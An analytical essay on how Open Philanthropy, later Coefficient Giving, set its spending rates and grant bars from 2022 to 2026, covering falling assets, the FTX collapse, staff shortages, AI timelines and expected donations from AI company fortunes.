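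The results also depend on how fast funds grow. Cook and Corlouer assumed that funds were growing by 20% a year and that growth would slow to 8.5%, based partly on $17 billion held by FTX's founder, whose company collapsed the following month. They also tested growth of 5% and 10%, which gave lower spending rates that were still above the actual one. A higher discount rate, a larger starting fund or weaker diminishing returns raised the spending rate. Less obviously, so did a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that gives the funder time to spend some of its savings. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said each guess got at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more.

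*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* found a much lower best spending rate, which never exceeded 5% a year even with aggressive timelines. Its model treats money left over after AGI as valuable, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well and so has no use for savings afterwards. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether philanthropy will still be useful after AGI.

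For Open Philanthropy in 2022, the more important problem was probably that Cook and Corlouer held diminishing returns constant over time. They acknowledged that real funders lacked the capacity to vet grants and had too few large, high-return projects. They also thought funders could ease both shortages by starting new projects and hiring grantmakers, and that money would then go further later. Such a funder might do best to spend heavily on building capacity first and raise its total spending as the field grew, even if it expected AGI quite soon.

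## Falling assets, the FTX collapse and a higher bar, 2022 to 2024

Falling share prices cut Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40% in the first half of 2022, so in July it decided to give $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations that year instead of the planned $500 million. It still expected to spend more in total than in any earlier year, both in dollars and as a share of its assets.

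### Bednets and research

A funder that loses money should raise its bar, because it can no longer fund as far down its list of possible grants. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explained why a higher bar cuts funding for some causes much more than others. Suppose a charity that distributes bednets can use its first $10 million at 1,100x and its next $10 million at 1,000x, by moving on to a place with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might use its first $10 million at 2,000x but its next $10 million at only 500x, because few suitable specialists are looking for work. At a bar of 950x, the bednet charity gets $20 million and the research charity gets $10 million. If the bar rises to 1,050x, the bednet charity's funding falls to $10 million, while the research charity's stays the same.

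Most of GiveWell's recommendations resemble the bednet charity, so in theory their funding should have fallen by more than 40%. It ended up only 30% below the plan because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of opportunities at least eight times as good as cash transfers, and Open Philanthropy had expected about $430 million. The bar therefore rose partly because the available grants had improved.

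### FTX and the pause

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and it supported much of the same work as Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by September, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's leaders resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

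Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but Karnofsky quickly paused most new longtermist commitments, including grants to grow the effective altruism community. He made exceptions for urgent grants and kept existing promises. He expected the Future Fund's grantees to turn to Open Philanthropy, which would then have to choose among more projects. It also had less money, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. The field was growing too, so there would be more to fund each year. Press estimates overstated the losses. Kahn put Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, but Karnofsky said that such figures left out money already in foundations.

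The pause ended after less than two months. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, described how Open Philanthropy had set a new bar:

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. Of any two grants, the one they would keep if they could keep only one ranked higher.
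2. Open Philanthropy worked out how much it could spend each year if the longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. It assumed that this portfolio would get 30–50% of all its funding.
3. It divided the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable budget with room for growth. It would fund everything in the top four tiers, and fifth-tier grants under certain conditions, such as being quick to investigate.

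About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants from those 18 months, by value, would have reached the top four tiers, and another 30% the fifth. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have passed overall.

Earlier grants that would have failed the higher bar weren't necessarily mistakes. One of them helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful. Berger later regretted not objecting to that grant because it harmed other people's reputations. But he also argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, the funder was spending too cautiously before.

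The new bar came from a budget, whereas the "last dollar" approach starts from the value of future grants. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to estimate that value and didn't trust any enough to overrule his informal judgement. He wrote that roughly doubling spending would use up the capital in about 20 years. At a 5% return after inflation, that pace means spending about 8% of the starting capital each year, so actual spending was about 4%. This was well above the 1% that critics cited, but low enough that the money would never run out at that return.

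The inputs Karnofsky described did not include AI timelines. He thought it made little difference whether the money lasted 20 years or 50, because even the 50-year schedule would spend about 5.5% a year. But the choice greatly affects how much would be left when transformative AI arrives. By the end of 2040, close to Cotra's median estimate at the time, the 20-year schedule would leave about 15% of the starting capital and the 50-year schedule more than 85%.

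Outsiders couldn't apply the new bar, because Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with particular past grants. Some readers asked Karnofsky to publish the ranking, and several grantees said they would be happy for people to see their tiers. Others feared people would mistake a judgement of one grant for a judgement of the whole organisation.

### A bar of 2,000x

In October 2023 Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who had recently taken over the global health and wellbeing portfolio from him, announced that its bar had risen from 1,100–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x. A grant now had to avert a DALY for about $50, compared with roughly $87 before. Open Philanthropy would give $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years, or $100 million a year, down from $350 million in 2022. GiveWell estimated that preventing a death cost about $5,000, so the $250 million annual reduction was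 enough to prevent about 50,000 deaths a year, and it mattered a great deal whether Open Philanthropy's other grants did more good.

The spending model can roughly account for a cut of this size. If doubling the funding for GiveWell's recommendations lowers their marginal value by 23%, raising the bar from 1,150x to 2,000x would cut the amount worth giving by about 77%, from $350 million to $80 million. The same increase would cut funding by a little over 40% for a cause with logarithmic returns, which Berger and Oehlsen thought more typical of research and advocacy.

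However, this treats Open Philanthropy as the only donor. GiveWell's median forecast was that other donors would give $421 million in 2024, enough to cover many of its best grants, so applying the model strictly would have cut Open Philanthropy's share further, perhaps to zero. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged GiveWell's marginal grants might be up to 30% less cost-effective than the new bar. They committed the money anyway, partly because they weren't sure the gap was real and partly because they felt an obligation to a long-standing partner. They warned it might be the last large commitment.

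Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the higher bar. Its assets were about a third below their level at the end of 2021. It had found more high-value grants through new programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality and research on neglected diseases. And it was reconsidering how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks.

The fall in assets can't explain much of the bar's rise since July 2022, because assets were down even further then, by 40%, and the bar was only 1,100–1,200x. Assets had fallen by half before recovering, which may have made Open Philanthropy more cautious, but the other two reasons probably account for most of the rise.

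In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said that the gap left by FTX and the surge of interest in AI had strengthened the case for putting marginal money into catastrophic risks. It planned to roughly double that spending over the next few years while keeping the higher bar it had set after the FTX collapse. AI progress therefore helped raise the bar for health grants, which faced more competition for the same fortune.

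Even the plan to double spending was cautious, given Open Philanthropy's estimate that the set of catastrophic risk grants above its bar had been growing by about 50% a year. Three more years at that rate would make the set 3.4 times as large, so a funder that only doubled its spending would have to leave many good grants unfunded or raise its bar again. There were early signs that the growth was slowing, as spending in this portfolio hardly rose in 2023, when Open Philanthropy expanded it mostly by hiring.

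### Short timelines and a shortage of grantmakers

One critic said the plan might be "wildly conservative". The critic estimated that Open Philanthropy spent at most $150 million a year on AI risk out of more than $20 billion, or less than 1%, and that doubling this would still leave it under 2%. Yet many people who had thought hard about AI timelines gave median estimates of less than ten years, and some gave less than five.

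These percentages look especially small because the total they are based on includes money meant for global health. Cook and Corlouer counted only the roughly $4 billion available for AI risk, and $150 million is almost 4% of that. Even double that share, 7.5%, is far below their model's recommended rate of 25–35% a year for a median AGI date of 2030.

Staff answered that they mainly lacked qualified people to make the grants. *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023) explains that Nick Beckstead had run a team of three for technical AI safety, or research on making AI systems safe, but all three left for other roles in 2021. Beckstead went on to lead the FTX Future Fund. Cotra took over the grantmaking in October 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding. For most of the next year she was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical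 safety research. She put off open calls for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

The shortage of grantmakers was only part of the explanation. Favaloro, who later took over this work, agreed that having too few grantmakers had held it back, but also noted that few excellent projects were ready for funding. In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Berger wrote that the roughly $50 million committed to technical safety research in 2024 had been too little. He blamed both the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that more capable AI systems were making this research more useful, and more staff might not have corrected that misjudgment of the grants' value.

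A funder short of staff can also move more money per hour, such as by making larger grants to organisations it already knows. Karnofsky's rule for fifth-tier grants allowed for this by accepting somewhat weaker grants if they were quick to check. The issue came up again in 2026 in the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, where a reader named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups with funding gaps were waiting for a decision, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet the bar. More grantmakers would help only the groups that were waiting.

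### Should a dollar do equal good every year?

Vasco Grilo, a sceptic of short timelines, thought outside donors had no special reason to hurry. If Open Philanthropy believed its marginal AI safety grants did more good in 2025 than in 2029, he reasoned, it should move money from 2029 to 2025 until the difference disappeared, so its budget should already reflect any such belief. Anyone who still expected marginal grants to do less good later was implying that Open Philanthropy had planned badly.

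Another donor replied that Open Philanthropy lacked the capacity to make more grants right away, so people who could find good grants themselves might do unusually well by giving early. Grilo answered that the same reasoning applies to hiring, and that a funder should spend on recruitment until the last dollar does as much good there as in grants. On this view, a persistent staff shortage would itself be a mistake.

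The argument needs a correction for investment returns. At 5% a year, a dollar saved from 2025 to 2029 grows to about $1.22, so the last dollar spent in 2025 should do about 22% more good than the last dollar spent in 2029. A well-run fund would therefore expect the value of its marginal grants to decline somewhat over time.

A larger gap suggests either a mistake or a limit that money can't remove quickly. Hiring was partly such a limit, and a search for a senior technical grantmaker failed in 2024. But Karnofsky had called AI risk an outstanding cause in 2016, and the old team had left in 2021, so Open Philanthropy had time to prepare. Berger acknowledged in his review of 2023 that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Limited capacity explains why a dollar could do more good in some years than in others, but Grilo was right that such a gap would point to earlier mistakes.

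### The founders' attention

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. By default it would also stop entering new causes in the near term, though it still planned to increase its giving overall. It was limiting its causes because each one took its leaders' time and energy, and rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin". Good Ventures made the decision itself and accepted that it was probably passing up significant opportunities to do good.

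It didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but they included work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. It also declined to enter research on whether digital minds could matter morally, though it reopened that area in October 2025. Other donors replaced some of the funding. A grantee wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...* that another foundation had agreed to fund its insect welfare work through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

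Moskovitz defended the decision in an online discussion. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more finite than capital, and that "PR risk" was too narrow a name for the problem. He gave the example of local hostility he had faced because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz himself hadn't voted for the man. He had once suggested passing money to an independent grantmaker, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. Having more donors might remove limits like these in a way that more money wouldn't.

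Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety community organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, was the most persistent critic. During the discussion he argued that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for Moskovitz and Tuna not valuing the work, and that the cuts would discourage people from pursuing unpopular but important ideas. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a later version of his criticism, in which he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. He said grants then had to carry an *obviously* low reputational risk, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

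Open Philanthropy's staff had already acknowledged that they faced more constraints and would recommend fewer grants that used up Good Ventures' attention. In a written reply to the podcast, they disputed how much difference this made, since they could take proposals to more than 20 other donors. They also said that good proposals were scarcer than money in AI policy work aimed at conservatives. Habryka replied that other donors rejected most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations and that the change had discouraged people who might have made good proposals.

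Part of Habryka's account is well supported. Months before the exits, Open Philanthropy had written that Tuna and Moskovitz would have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone. It's much harder to tell whether grants had to be *obviously* safe. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, which is more than the exits removed. But those donors chose causes by their own preferences and might not want to fund the ones Good Ventures had left. The 5% figure also leaves out projects that people never proposed and causes that Good Ventures never entered. The freeze on new causes may have mattered more than the exits, because new programmes had recently supplied many of the grants that pushed the global health bar to 2,000x.

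## Shorter AI timelines and faster spending, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Open Philanthropy still called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" on risks from AI. Berger wrote that much depended on whether staff could find grants that would use the money well and quickly. By late 2026 the organisation, now named Coefficient Giving, was committing about six times as much a year to AI safety as in 2024, and had raised its pledge to GiveWell's recommendations from $100 million to $1 billion a year.

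### The new spending figures

Total giving passed $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. More than $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. They were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), with $352 million committed in August alone. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. Biosecurity grants grew at a similar pace, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in roughly the first eight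 months of 2026.

Global health changed little until July 2026, and then very quickly.

| Announced | Pledge to GiveWell's recommendations | Global health bar |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | about 2,100x |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | about 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026, replacing the $175 million | about 1,000x |
| November 2026 | a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 | no new figure |

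Good Ventures' available assets grew by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, but the bar barely fell that December. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that new programmes had found enough good grants to use up most of the extra money. Staff had also rechecked how GiveWell's estimates compare with their own, and GiveWell's grants looked 44% better than before. This closed the gap of up to 30% that staff had tolerated in 2023.

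The comparison also showed how rough these bars are. When researchers from both organisations assessed the same sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's, a larger difference than the twofold cut from 2,000x to 1,000x.

The size of the July increase is close to what the old spending model would predict. On its assumption about diminishing returns to GiveWell's recommendations, halving the bar multiplies the amount worth giving by about 6.3, which takes $175 million to $1.1 billion. (As before, this treats Coefficient Giving as the only donor.)

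Much of this money hasn't gone out yet. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) reported in September that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, less than the AI safety commitments and the GiveWell pledge combined. Some AI grants cover several years. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had funded only $373.4 million of GiveWell's recommendations by the end of November. GiveWell would have to grow a great deal to use the rest of the pledge, since it directed $427 million from all its donors in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026).

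### The reasons, in order

Coefficient Giving's first reason for spending faster on AI safety was shorter timelines. In September 2026 the head of its catastrophic risks work wrote that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The official's own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and daily experience of using AI. The second reason was a possible wave of new donors. Organisations need time to plan and hire, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money they receive in two years.

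The announcement didn't include a date or probability for any of this. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had a long quantitative forecast, but Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who had done much of that research, all left in 2025. Berger described rebuilding an AI research team as a "potential priority" for 2026. The case for spending faster therefore seems to rest mostly on staff's judgement of recent progress.

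The case for faster spending doesn't rest entirely on timelines. Coefficient Giving thought most of its AI work was worth doing even if transformative AI was a long way off. AI progress had also made technical safety research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. Berger gave this as the reason for increasing grants for that research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

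The reasons for spending more ranked differently in global health. In Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing portfolio, said the most important factor was that they expected more money later, from Good Ventures and others. They called AI progress "a secondary factor". The third factor was that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and Berger and Reid were now more willing to defer to that preference because they expected more money.

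Berger and Reid also said they "do not have the same timelines", but not what either believed. Since both supported the $1 billion, the decision probably didn't depend on anyone's exact forecast. Berger's views had changed. He wrote in March that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that each year he had half expected a slowdown that didn't come.

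In November Reid put the reasons in a different order. He attributed the $3.5 billion "primarily" to the founders' wish to spend faster, and defended the faster pace with the same two arguments, about future money and the time grantees need to grow. His explanation of the pace didn't mention AI progress, though he wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as in July. He also linked to an essay about AI wealth when he mentioned the "other funders" he expected. By then AI figured in the stated case for global health spending mainly as a source of donors.

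The staff became more willing to act on the founders' preference because the amount of money they expected had changed. The preference itself was old, so it can't explain the timing alone.

One critic has argued that Coefficient Giving was slow mainly because Moskovitz didn't want to spend faster, and that if he did, it could lower its bar or give more to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving did both in 2026. It had said since December 2025 that Good Ventures wanted to speed up. Coefficient Giving isn't a neutral source on its largest funder, but the spending supports its claim, and so does the 2020 allocation, which the founders' preference had increased. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate". Before 2026, spending seems to have been limited mostly by the advisers' bar and their shortage of staff. The critic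 has a better case that the funders restricted what the money could fund, since Good Ventures itself decided to leave several causes in 2024.

### How timelines affect each portfolio

A grant for AI safety has to produce results before the AI systems it concerns are in use. If those systems arrive in 2029, even excellent research that finishes in 2032 is nearly useless. With shorter timelines, the research has to finish sooner, and grants to train new researchers have to be made even earlier than grants for the research.

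Health grants don't face this deadline, but Berger and Reid argued that transformative AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need help. Money saved for bednets in 2040 might then do little good, while bednets bought today save children's lives whatever happens later. This is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, but it doesn't settle how large that budget should be compared with the AI safety budget.

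A simple illustration, which is not Coefficient Giving's own model, shows how the arguments about other donors and about AI combine. Suppose a health funder has $2 billion to spend over two periods. Benefits are logarithmic in each period's total spending, and savings earn no return. Other donors will add $1 billion in the second period. If the funder gives *x* billion now, the second period gets 3 − *x*, so the funder maximises

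ln(*x*) + ln(3 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 1.5. With no other donors it would have split its money evenly and given $1 billion now. This is the smoothing argument: a funder with cash should spend early and leave more of the later period to donors who can't give yet.

If there is a probability *p* that later money isn't needed, the second term shrinks to (1 − *p*) ln(3 − *x*), and the best amount to give now becomes 3 / (2 − *p*). At *p* = 20%, that is about $1.67 billion. With these numbers, the other donors matter more than AI, as in the July ranking. The chance that later money isn't needed would have to reach 50% to increase giving now by as much as the other donors do, and the funder would then give away everything at once.

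Coefficient Giving, however, doesn't know how much others will give. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it judged that future funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. A shortfall does more harm than an equal windfall does good. The last three rows of the table replace the certain $1 billion with equal chances of $0 and $2 billion.

| Money from others in the second period | Chance that later money isn't needed | Best amount to give now |
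|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.00 billion |
| $1 billion | 0% | $1.50 billion |
| $1 billion | 20% | $1.67 billion |
| Nothing or $2 billion | 0% | $1.22 billion |
| Nothing or $2 billion | 20%, independent of the money | $1.33 billion |
| Nothing or $2 billion | 20%, only when the $2 billion arrives | $1.27 billion |

Every version with other donors still favours giving more than half the money now, but uncertainty removes much of the increase. The illustration leaves out absorptive capacity, which favours giving more now, because if a charity can only double its work each year, early grants determine how much it can use later.

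### Building capacity, and running short of staff

Much of the new spending is meant to create organisations that can use later money. In September, Coefficient Giving announced Launchpad Funds, which offers up to $50 million or more to new or growing global health funds, each with one person responsible for solving a particular problem. Coefficient Giving favours funds that could eventually absorb at least $100 million from other donors. The $2 billion for malaria works partly through a new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. Reid hopes the partnership will become a channel for much larger sums.

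Some charities say they are ready to spend more. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the foundation could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $212 million for the foundation's bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

AI safety had fewer organisations of that size, so Coefficient Giving changed how it makes grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Most of the catastrophic risk grants over $20 million that it has ever made date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous research on alignment,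 meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

It also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, received $36 million in November 2025, and within a year staff recommended over $70 million more for the next two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four.

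In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to work out what Coefficient Giving should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams still spread their grants across different possible timelines. *Project Tailwind* (2026) is Coefficient Giving's open call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. The organisation thinks many suitable people now work at the leading AI companies.

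The main limit is still staff time. Coefficient Giving planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, but some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. The shift towards starting organisations worsens the shortage at first, because finding a founder and shaping a project takes far more work per dollar than renewing a grant. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* reports that good grants go unmade across the field because there are too few people to investigate them. Quicker approvals help, but they leave fewer chances to catch a bad grant, and the grants are now much larger.

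### Betting on AI fortunes

The money Coefficient Giving expects depends heavily on two companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The other large source is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

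In a July discussion, published in the magazine Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the two sources together at perhaps $400 billion. If the donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. He thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that the range of outcomes was very wide. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion would flow into philanthropy over several years.

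Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, doubted the 10% figure. He said that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich had given away only 1–1.5% a year, which on $400 billion would be $4–6 billion. Many new donors will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that industry reports put the figure at 15–20%, but pointed out that some funds can pay out almost nothing even when the average is high. He also said the forecast might be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within 10 or 20 years should want to give before then.

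Berger expected well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of organisations like his. Coefficient Giving describes future health funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which supports global health. If each is half of what it expects, health funding will be an eighth of the expected amount. The first money will also take time to arrive, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

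In July Berger and Reid called the $1 billion for GiveWell "a one-off surge". Four months later, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Coefficient Giving pledged even more for 2027. Reid didn't mention the listing, but a successful listing would have made the expected money seem more likely to arrive. If the money doesn't come, charities that have hired for a much larger budget may have to shrink.

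AI companies' shares will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly. This helps AI safety because the donors would be richest when the work is most urgent. But money that arrives a year before transformative AI can't buy five years of research or training, so a funder with cash should build the field now and count on AI fortunes to expand it later. For global health the link is unhelpful, because if AI stalls, the shares may fall and leave the new donors with the least to give while poverty continues. That is why the last row of the second table favours giving slightly less now than the row above it.

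Moskovitz, who founded Good Ventures with Tuna, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit, according to a New York Times story that Matrice Jacobine (2026) quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit and said they moved the stake so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling the shares. Coefficient Giving expects more money from Good Ventures partly because of "extremely volatile assets", but it hasn't said whether they include this stake.

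Critics see a conflict of interest because Coefficient Giving funds groups that scrutinise AI companies, while its main donors invested in one of those companies and many of the donors it hopes to attract work there. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the share prices of the companies being scrutinised.

Berger replied in September that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In October it adopted a rule that it will give the Against Malaria Foundation any equity it receives from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work credibly independent. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz also spoke against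 a shareholder's interests, saying that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

These steps address personal profit better than they address the budget's link to Anthropic's share price. The new rule covers future equity, so it doesn't appear to apply to the Anthropic stake, and outsiders can't tell what that stake will fund while its owner is secret. A higher share price would still mean more money for the causes Coefficient Giving supports, even if nobody there profits personally.
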